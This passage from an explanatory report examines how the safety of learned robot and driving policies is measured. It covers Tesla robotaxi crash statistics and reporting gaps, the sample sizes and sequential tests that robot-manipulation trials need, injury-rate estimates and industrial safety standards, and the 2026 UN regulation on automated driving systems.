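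On the other hand, the monitors could press a stop button, so some crashes that the policy would have had are missing from the data. Tesla also reclassified a July 2025 collision in December, from property damage only to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

Tesla began to remove the monitors on 22 January 2026. Driverless mileage grew slowly at first. On a July earnings call, the company claimed 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). No one can check the incident count, because "notable" is so vague. By 3 September the total had passed one million miles, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

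In October, Tesla published a safety report with defined outcomes. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), it recorded 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla uses local police data to estimate how many of each outcome human drivers would have had over the same distance. The zero-event bound in the last column is relative to that estimate.

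| Outcome | Expected of people | Chance of none, if Tesla's cars were as dangerous as people | Highest rate compatible with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 0.01% | 33% of the human rate |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% | 73% of the human rate |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | About 0.5 | 61% | 6 times the human rate |

The chances come from the Poisson formula, so the first is exp(−9.1). If Tesla's estimates and counts are right, its driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and very probably fewer airbag deployments. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have a clean record with pedestrians and cyclists most of the time. The record is also almost no evidence about deaths, because at the urban rate from Teoh and colleagues' study, human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.07 fatal crashes over this distance.

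A clean record over 3.1 million miles also doesn't show that Tesla is safer than Waymo. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two over that distance and have a 12% chance of having none.

The data cover difficult conditions even less well. Austin supplied 68% of the miles. Tesla's cars drove 862,000 miles at night and 113,000 in rain. At Tesla's figure for the average human crash rate, people would have had only about a third of an injury crash in those rainy miles, so the absence of one is very weak evidence that the system is safe in rain. The system is already under investigation over its handling of reduced visibility.

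### How firm is the zero?

The result for injuries depends on the human benchmark and on Tesla having counted every injury crash. Tesla's estimate implies that human drivers have 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. For Austin, Teoh and colleagues estimated 1.42 and Waymo estimated 3.25. The estimates differ mainly because Teoh and colleagues and Waymo treated unreported crashes and the location of driving differently. If the lower rate applied to all of Tesla's driverless miles, human drivers would have had about 4.4 injury crashes over that distance. The next table shows the chance that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had no more than the number of injury crashes in the first column.

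| Injury crashes | With 9.1 expected | With 4.4 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 18% |

The conclusion holds even on the low benchmark if there were no injury crashes, but with one it misses the usual 5% standard on that benchmark. The airbag result is more fragile, because halving Tesla's estimate of 4.1 alone would raise the chance of a clean record to 13%.

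There may well have been one injury crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes to the end of September in the data NHTSA released in November. One of them, in August or September, caused an injury that needed hospital treatment, and it falls within the period of Tesla's report. The newsletter may have misread an entry, Tesla may have learned of the injury after publishing, or the two may define an injury crash differently. One crash would hardly change the comparison with Tesla's benchmark, but Tesla should explain the discrepancy because a single injury crash would make its headline false.

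Outsiders can't easily check, because Tesla has often withheld its crash descriptions. NHTSA's rules let a company mark them as confidential business information, and Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla did so. Teoh and colleagues' check on Waymo depended on such descriptions.

### The crash reports released in November

The robotaxis' driverless crash rate appears to have fallen by more than half, contrary to the newsletter's claim that they are getting worse. By the newsletter's count, the 24 crashes came at three a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was growing fast. The first nine crashes came in roughly 380,000 miles, or about 24 per million miles. The other 15 came in roughly the next 1.6 million miles, or about 9 per million. These rates are rough because Tesla's mileage figures are approximate and don't line up exactly with the ends of the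 months.

Many of these crashes may also be trivial. Soha (2026), a Vietnamese news site, describes the eight in the November release that involved the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and all four happened below 5 miles per hour in car parks or narrow junctions and hurt nobody. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and supervising drivers in other states. In one, a Cybercab hit another vehicle at 53 miles per hour on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four supervised crashes.

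Adding the two groups together to get "eight Cybercab crashes" is misleading because the Philadelphia crash had a driver in the car and belongs in the supervised record. Soha takes the difference in speeds as a sign that Tesla still struggles with fast driving, but nobody can tell from the speeds without knowing how many miles the cars drove at each one.

More importantly, Motorhead found five crashes in the reports in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them since monitors began to leave the cars in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. The newsletter found no such crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Waymo's remote staff give the car information but don't drive it.

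The crashes under remote control followed from the policy's failure to carry on, though they weren't steering errors by the policy. A fair account of the driverless service should include them, because passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the whole system, including its operators and their video link, but they should be recorded separately, as takeovers, when assessing the learned policy. According to the newsletter, Tesla reported all five with its system "verified engaged", and in two of the reports it left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. Someone reading only the data fields would have blamed the policy for both of those crashes.

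If remote operators regularly guide cars out of trouble, they deserve some of the credit for the miles driven without a crash, just as owners do when they supervise their own cars. To judge how much, one would need to know how often operators take control, how far they drive and what the car was about to do. Remote operators can't do everything a driver on board can. They may have time to steer a stopped car around a lorry, but they are unlikely to prevent a collision that develops in one second.

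### What Tesla's supervised miles can contribute

Supervised driving is still useful for validating the driverless cars. Ten billion miles include many rare hazards, so engineers can use them to estimate how often each hazard occurs, which they need for accelerated testing. Owners' takeovers also show where the policy may be failing. Engineers could take a random sample of takeovers, simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, and count the crashes. They could then estimate c, the policy's own crash rate, by scaling this count up to all takeovers and adding the crashes that occurred under FSD.

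Tesla already has most of the tools for this, since Elluswamy describes replaying takeovers in the learned simulator. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated road users react, and it would miss errors that neither the owner nor the car noticed. Tesla could check the estimate against the driverless fleet's real crashes in the same cities. If they matched, the supervised miles would be much stronger evidence about cities where no driverless car has driven yet.

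New software makes such a check harder. Tesla began releasing version 15 to a small group of owners in November and claims that its new image-processing network, which the robotaxis also use, improves the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold. The release notes give neither the old rate nor the new one. Even if supervised driving has improved that much, the driverless cars could have new faults, and the 3.1 million miles in the October report were driven before this change.

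On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company didn't say whether this includes miles with monitors on board or tests before the service opened. If all the miles were driverless, the fleet must have averaged about 150,000 a day since 18 October, up from about 60,000 a day earlier that month. The fleet is growing quickly enough for that to be possible, but Tesla may instead have changed what it counts. If all 10 million miles were driverless and free of injury crashes, the zero-event bound on the injury-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's rate. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the total until Tesla says which miles it includes and how many crashes occurred over them.

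## Robot manipulation: trials with statistical controls

Testing a robot arm at a table is much easier than testing a car. Researchers can put the same apple in the same place for every policy, run each policy dozens of times and hide from the scorer which one is running. Even with these controls, most teams do far too few runs to show that one policy is better than another. A robot with a high success rate may also still be unsafe to stand next to.

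### The Toyota trial

The most careful trial of this kind, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), tested whether a robot learns a new task better if its policy has already imitated people at hundreds of other tasks. The team, from Toyota's research institute, calls such a policy a large behavior model (LBM). They trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team collected 545 of those hours, covering 532 tasks, mostly by having people steer pairs of robot arms remotely. The rest came from public datasets.

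For tasks in the LBM's training data, they then compared three policies: the LBM without further training, the LBM after further training on that task (fine-tuning), and a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. For new tasks they compared only the last two, because they didn't expect the LBM to succeed without fine-tuning. All the policies used the same network design, so any difference should come from the training. Tests on the real robots went as follows.

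1. The evaluator sees a picture of the starting scene laid over the live camera image, and moves the objects until the two match.
2. Each policy attempts the task once from that scene, in random order. The evaluator resets the scene between attempts and doesn't know which policy is running.
3. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot grasped the apple or dropped it.
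4. The evaluator sets up the next scene, with a new random order.

The random order stops changes in the room, such as fading daylight, from favouring one policy, and hiding the policy's identity stops the evaluator from being generous to the one they prefer. A separate group of people checked about a quarter of the scoring and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those runs.

The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on the real robots and 200 times in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real runs and over 47,000 simulated ones. The table shows in how many comparisons the fine-tuned LBM had a significantly higher success rate than the policy trained from scratch.

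| Tasks | Conditions | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the LBM's training data | Familiar | 2 of 3 | 3 of 16 |
| In the LBM's training data | Changed | 2 of 5 | 10 of 16 |
| New, long and difficult | Familiar | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| New, long and difficult | Changed | Not tested | 1 of 5 |

The changed conditions included new lighting and textures in simulation, and unfamiliar objects or a different robot station in the real tests. When the Toyota team pooled results across tasks, the fine-tuned LBM performed better than the other policy on real robots and in simulation, under both familiar and changed conditions. On many individual tasks, though, even 50 or 200 runs per policy were too few to show which was better.

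Fine-tuning also needed fewer demonstrations than training from scratch. On the difficult simulated tasks, the fine-tuned LBM needed less than 30% of the task's data to match the policy trained from scratch. On a real breakfast-table task, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them. Without fine-tuning, the LBM had no consistent advantage, even on tasks from its training data.

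This is good evidence that broad training helps, but it doesn't measure how reliable the robots are. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because if every policy passes a task, or every policy fails it, the results can't be used to rank them. They could have raised or lowered the success rates by changing how widely the objects were scattered.

The trial had two other weaknesses. After the tests, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real tests would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in simulation, where a corrected model did about as well as the original under familiar conditions and better under changed ones. The error therefore probably made the LBM look worse than it should have. The team also tested only one trained copy of each policy, so the confidence intervals don't account for random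 variation between training runs, which changed results a lot in the NoCrash driving benchmark.

The researchers say they could detect many of their effects only because they used larger samples and more careful statistics than is usual in robotics. They see a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

### How many runs a success rate needs

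A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs could still fail up to about 14% of the time, based on the 95% confidence bound from the zero-event calculation.

Comparing two policies takes more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

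runs. The difference is squared, as it was in RAND's calculation for driverless cars, so small improvements are very expensive to prove.

| True success rates | Runs needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,315 |

In each of the last three rows, one policy fails half as often as the other. As robots improve, it takes more runs to prove each further halving.

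*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that robot researchers usually run between 10 and 60 trials per setting. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%, a comparison with 50 trials of each has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A significant result would also overstate the true 10-point gap, because the observed gap has to be at least about 14 points to count as significant. A literature made up of such comparisons would miss many real improvements and exaggerate many others.

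### Stopping early without cheating

If 50 runs leave the result unclear, doing 20 more and testing again raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real difference, and each further test raises it more. A researcher who compares two identical policies, tests at the 5% level up to five times at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result will report a difference about 14% of the time.

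Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP that lets researchers check the results after every pair of runs. The researchers first choose the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of runs. Software then works out, for every possible count of successes, whether to declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or continue. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum, the test ends with neither policy declared better.

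If the new policy is no better than the old one, STEP keeps the chance of ever declaring it better below the chosen rate, whatever the two success rates are and however early the test stops. This guarantee assumes that the runs are independent and their starting scenes come from the same distribution. It doesn't cover the size of the improvement or performance in other scenes. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer runs than the best earlier sequential tests.

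STEP works only with pass-or-fail results, so it treats a robot that drops the last plate the same as one that never moves. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), an extension called N-SCORE accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that the robot completed. The test keeps a running total X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs,

new X = old X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)],

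where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses before it sees the scores. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the test declares the new policy better only if X reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the new policy. If that policy is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Suppose the new policy scores 0.8 in every run, the old one scores 0.4, and ξ stays at 0.5. X, the gambler's money, then grows by a factor of 1.2 with each pair of runs and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

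In Snyder and colleagues' tests on existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests on pass-or-fail results. But its guarantee applies only to the average score. If a new policy always gets 90% of the way through a task but never finishes, while the old one finishes 70% of the time and otherwise does nothing, N-SCORE will correctly find that the new policy has the higher average, even though the old one is the better choice for anyone who wants the task finished.

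### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Simulation is much cheaper than real testing but can overestimate or underestimate real performance. On two tasks in the Toyota trial, all the policies did better on the real robots than in simulation. For one of these tasks, this was probably because the simulator cut off slow runs that a human evaluator would have let finish.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real runs to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Their method, SureSim, recreates a large number of real scenes in simulation and runs the policy in all of them. The researchers then pick a small random sample of the same scenes and run the policy there for real. The estimate is

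real success rate ≈ average simulated result over all scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The researchers also test 50 of those scenes on a real robot, where the policy succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 82% in simulation. The simulator overestimates success by 16 points in those 50 scenes, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 64%.

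SureSim's 95% confidence interval contains the true average at least 95% of the time, no matter how poor the simulator is or how few real runs there are. This holds only if the scenes are independent draws from the conditions of interest and the researchers choose the paired scenes at random. A poor simulator makes the interval wider.

Whether SureSim saves any real runs depends on how well the simulator predicts results in individual scenes. If a policy succeeds half the time both in simulation and in reality, its real results have a variance of 0.25, and the real-minus-simulated differences have a variance equal to the share of scenes where the two disagree. With enough simulated runs, the correction therefore helps only if the two agree in more than 75% of scenes. Even a simulator that gives the right overall success rate could be useless if it predicts success and failure in the wrong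 scenes. Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% of the real runs with two policies, and describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to save any.

Better simulators should increase the savings. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built from phone scans of the workspace and videos of people handling the objects. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly across policies for packing a soft toy, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a block, so the simulator can help researchers choose which policies to test on a real robot.

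SureSim can't do much for rare accidents. If a robot arm injures someone once in 10,000 runs and the simulator doesn't model that kind of accident, 50 paired runs will almost certainly miss it. Even with no accidents in those runs, the upper bound on the accident rate is 6%, far too high for any workplace.

### Four policies and one green ball

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compares four popular policies as the number of demonstrations grows, using 1,340 tests on a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The robot had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and leave two red balls alone. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which had already learned from images, text and recordings of other robots. The table gives the number of successes for each policy.

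| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

π0.5 was clearly better than ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but had no measurable advantage with 100 or 200. ACT's lead with 100 and 200 could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.16), and Cowling doesn't claim that ACT is better in general. He tested the two policies on different days, and the light was dimmer for π0.5. He also trained each policy for a fixed number of steps, so with 200 demonstrations π0.5 was trained on each video frame only about twice and may have been undertrained. Testing the policies in random order, as Toyota did, would have dealt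 with the difference in lighting but not with the possible undertraining.

Small decisions in training mattered more than most of the differences between policies. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 runs when Cowling fine-tuned only 0.07% of its parameters, and in 130 of 200 when he fine-tuned 16.7% of them on the same demonstrations. Someone who had tried only the first version would have concluded that π0.5 doesn't work on this arm.

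With Diffusion Policy, the arm at first failed to start in 106 of 110 runs. The demonstrations opened with a pause of about three seconds before the operator moved, and the policy had evidently learned to imitate it. After Cowling cut the pause from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs. SmolVLA, which he trained on the uncut recordings, froze in 94 of 200 runs. Similarly, one of the Toyota team's fine-tuned policies didn't move in 89 of 200 simulated runs of a task. NoCrash's driving policies also learned to stay still when they were already still.

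Cowling also ran 12 pairs of tests, each pair using the same trained policy on the same ten ball placements. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of two successes out of ten, and a third of the placements changed from success to failure or the reverse. He estimates that two policies tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an implausible explanation. He scored the tests himself and knew which policy was running, but he checked every score against the recordings and corrected 2% of them.

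### A robot that holds the thread

In surgery, an assistant often keeps the thread taut while the surgeon stitches. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a low-cost arm to do this from 160 demonstrations, using a silicone pad in place of a patient. They tested each policy 20 times on finding and grasping the thread, first with the blue surgical drape from the demonstrations and then without it.

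| Policy | Drape in place | Drape removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% |
| π0 | 75% | 50% |

The differences in the first column are too small to rank the policies. Even the gap between 75% and 50% (15 successes and 10) would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the two policies were equally good. Chance can't explain how far ACT and Diffusion Policy fell without the drape. These policies had apparently learned to rely on the background, and an operating theatre won't look exactly like the laboratory.

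ACT scored lowest in Wang and colleagues' tests, with 160 demonstrations, but highest in Cowling's, with 100 and 200. The tasks and training differed, and Wang and colleagues used π0, an earlier model than π0.5. A ranking on one task is therefore a weak guide to the ranking on another.

Wang and colleagues then had a surgeon sew with π0's help, and the robot handled 23 of 25 stitches (92%). This is higher than π0's 75% partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one would for a human assistant. The 92% therefore measures the robot and the surgeon together, as supervised mileage measures a car and its driver. At 92% per stitch, a 30-stitch closure would have only an 8% chance of finishing without interruption. The trial also couldn't test what happens when the robot pulls too hard, because the silicone pad doesn't tear or bleed like tissue.

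### Corrections and rewards in π*0.6

Physical Intelligence, the American company that developed π0 and π0.5, combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning in *π\*0.6* (2025).

1. A policy learns the task from demonstrations.
2. The robot practises. A person takes over when it goes wrong, and someone marks each run as a success or a failure.
3. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for runs that fail.
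4. Software labels an action as good if it brought the finish closer than that network expected. Human corrections always count as good.
5. The policy trains on all of the recordings, with the label as an extra input. In use, engineers fix the label at "good".

Suppose the second network predicts 200 remaining steps, then 120 after the robot has taken 50 steps. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions were 30 steps better than expected. Like Intervention Weighted Regression, this method learns from the robot's own actions as well as from the takeovers, but the labels help it avoid copying the robot's mistakes.

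The company reports that the method more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. It also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. Long runs like these test endurance better than 20 separate attempts do. But the company was testing its own method, and to work out a failure rate for the espresso run, one would also need to know how many drinks the robot made, how many it spoiled and how often someone stepped in.

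Like ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, the labels do not account for damage. A robot that splashes hot coffee on a bystander but still serves the cup quickly would get good labels unless someone marked the run as a failure.

### Success and harm

A robot can fail at a task harmlessly or complete it while hurting someone, so its success rate doesn't measure safety. In Cowling's tests, the failures include 259 runs in which the gripper never closed around the ball and 25 in which the arm hit the basket, and the success rate counts them all the same way. It would also count a run as a success even if the arm hit the table on its way to the basket.

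Prediction error was a poor guide to closed-loop driving, and it can also hide harm. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) describes two imaginary policies for the same task. One follows the demonstration almost perfectly but swerves once and breaks a cup, while the other is slightly off throughout but does no damage. The first can have the lower average error. In the paper's simulations, ranking saved versions of a policy by squared error did not show which would succeed most often (the correlation was −0.22). A measure that gives large deviations more weight reached 0.83, though it still predicts success rather than harm.

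How often a robot hurts someone depends on at least three things, which one can write as

injuries per hour = dangerous movements per hour × chance that a person is in the way × chance that the protection fails.

In an invented example, a robot's policy makes one dangerous movement every ten hours, a person is within reach 1% of the time, and the protection fails once in 1,000 cases. The robot would injure someone about once in a million hours, or once in 1,000 hours without the protection. This calculation doesn't include the policy's success rate, which could improve while the number of dangerous movements stayed the same.

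### What the safety standards require

Industrial safety standards concentrate on the last two terms. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including the tool and the workpiece. The installer has to identify the hazards, reduce the risks and check that the protective measures work.

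If people share the robot's space, one option is to make it slow down or stop before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance between person and robot is the sum of how far the person can walk before the robot stops, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, its braking distance, and an allowance for measurement errors. Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, the minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres plus the allowance.

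Another option is to allow contact but limit its force. The 2016 specification that ISO has now incorporated into the standard gave limits for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons for a clamped hand and 65 for the face.

These measures work even if the policy is bad, because a separate safety controller can stop the arm regardless of what the neural network outputs. A factory can therefore use a policy that nobody has validated, as long as the protection covers the hazards. This resembles SafetyNet's fallback layer, but the protection has its own sensors and has to meet its own reliability target. A common target for such functions allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, though this doesn't measure how often the policy will need the protection.

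The approach works less well as learned robots take on more human work. One of Toyota's tasks has the robot unsheathe a knife and slice an apple, and a blade isn't safe at the same force as a padded gripper. A robot assisting in surgery can't keep its distance from the patient. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover homes or hospitals, where other standards apply and untrained people, including children, may come within reach.

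Cutting the power is usually a good way to make a fixed arm safe, but a two-legged robot without power may fall on a person nearby. An ISO working group is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Their balance controller is part of the protection, so if it is a learned policy, engineers can no longer leave it out of the safety argument.

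### Injuries per hour

Published rates of injuries or near misses per hour for learned robots are hard to find. The closest figure here comes from Cowling's records. In 48 of his 1,340 runs, the arm collided with the basket, the table or the camera and the run failed. No run lasted more than 30 seconds, so the runs totaled at most 11.2 hours, with at least four such collisions per hour. These were bumps by a small arm, many under policies that barely worked, so they can't be converted into an injury rate. But the records show that a researcher can count unwanted contacts with little extra work.

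Robot trials involve far less exposure than driverless cars do. If nobody was hurt in Toyota's 1,800 real runs, the zero-event bound on the injury rate is one per 600 runs. For the 13-hour espresso run, again assuming no injuries, the bound is about one every four hours.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported about 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2023, or 1.2 per 100,000 hours. A company would need 250,000 hours of operation without an injury to show that its robots injure people less often than that. A hundred robots working day and night could reach this total in three and a half months. But the target is lenient, because the bureau's rate covers every cause, so a robot that matched it exactly would roughly double the risk to the person working beside it. Showing a tenth of that rate would take 2.5 million injury-free hours.

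Near misses are more common than injuries, so a company could measure them much sooner. It could log every emergency stop and every contact above a set force, along with the hours worked and how close people were. Researchers would then have to find out how many of these events occur per injury, since a robot that often brushes against shelves doesn't necessarily hurt people.

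## Approval before driverless service: the UN regulation of 2026 and Wayve in London

A factory can use a separate safety controller to limit a robot arm whose policy nobody has validated, but a driverless car shares the street with the public, so somebody has to judge its behaviour before it drives with no one at the wheel. Waymo needed tens of millions of driverless miles to build a convincing record on injuries, and a newcomer can't start driving such miles until a regulator allows it.

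On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers must use evidence gathered in advance to argue that their system is safe, and then monitor it in service. Ten weeks later, Wayve, a British company whose driving network learns from real driving data, began carrying Uber passengers in London with safety drivers on board.

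### Two agreements and a start date

The World Forum adopted two texts that share most of their technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal effect because they belong to separate treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. A government authority approves each type of vehicle, and other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template with no legal force. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts the process of writing some or all of the text into its own law, and a country that decides it can't do so sends the World Forum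 its reasons. China's representative said in January that her country's rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a formal notice dated 30 July 2026. The UN's own news story, republished in Global Issues as *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), gave a date about a month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation No. 185. The one-month figure may have come from the notice, which went out five weeks after the vote.

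Because of the waiting period, no authority could approve a car under Regulation No. 185 in 2026. The Global Technical Regulation has no such period, but it has no force in a country until that country adopts it.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain. These include systems that let a person look away from the road on a motorway but require that person to take over when asked. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

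The manufacturer first needs an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that someone has dealt with them. Under guidance proposed on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would check, for example, that the company recognises the risks of its work in its safety policy and shows there how staff take part in a culture of safety. An audit might reveal that a company's sales department overrules its engineers, but it can't show that the car brakes in time, because a company can follow good procedures and still build a bad planner.

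Evidence about the car itself goes into the safety case, which sets out claims and the arguments and evidence for them. It has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that no single method is enough. Much of the evidence on rare dangers has to come from simulation, because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions on a public road.

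The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, amendments proposed two weeks before the vote would require the manufacturer to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. The EU's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also allow virtual testing. They cover five properties of a simulator: what it can do, how closely it matches real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits its purpose.

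The last of these matters most for a network that drives from camera images. A simulator can reproduce braking distances to the centimetre and still be useless for testing whether the network recognises a wheelchair at night. A related problem arose in NVIDIA's scaling study when the networks had to interpret artificial images.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The cars must also store safety data, which under the June amendments would include images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The images would help with disputes like the one over how Tesla classifies crashes just after a takeover, because investigators could at least see what the car had driven into.

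The rules appear to set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft prescribes no "single, bright-line performance metric". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

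The EU's 2022 rules came closer to setting a number. A footnote suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation for bringing such systems to market. To support a claim that it meets that target, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's total. A developer can't collect that evidence before launch. If regulators made such a rate compulsory, they would have to either block every new system or accept a figure calculated from many assumptions.

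### Which human driver?

The UN rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

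The phrase resembles the test in ordinary traffic law. A British court finds someone guilty of careless driving if their driving fell below what it would expect of a competent and careful driver. The court judges a single piece of driving, but the standard is harder to apply to a fleet because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people average 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that drunk, distracted or speeding drivers account for 10% of the miles and 40% of the crashes. The other drivers then have 2.4 crashes in 900,000 miles, or about 2.7 per million. An automated system with 3 per million would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the average careful one. Waymo's injury rate is so far below the human average that this distinction may not matter for its cars, but it could matter for a newcomer with a small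 advantage.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes proposed wording for the official guidance that describes the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they had applied the concept, and no approach would be preferred in advance. One manufacturer might model a reference driver's reactions, while another might compare its car's behaviour with that of good drivers.

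That choice can decide the result. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes a reference driver for judging what happens when another car cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking, at about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity. On a city street, the same driver would need about 18 metres to stop from 20 miles per hour and about 13 metres from 15 miles per hour.

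If a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus 14 metres ahead, a driver who has already slowed to 15 miles per hour stops in time, but one still travelling at 20 hits the pedestrian at about 17 miles per hour.

An automated car with the same brakes might react in half a second but not slow down for buses. It could stop from 20 miles per hour in about 12 metres, so it would also avoid the pedestrian at 14 metres. If the pedestrian appeared only 8 metres ahead, both cars would hit them, the careful human's at about 15 miles per hour and the automated one at nearly 18. Which car is safer therefore depends on how often people step out at each distance.

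### Wayve's London service

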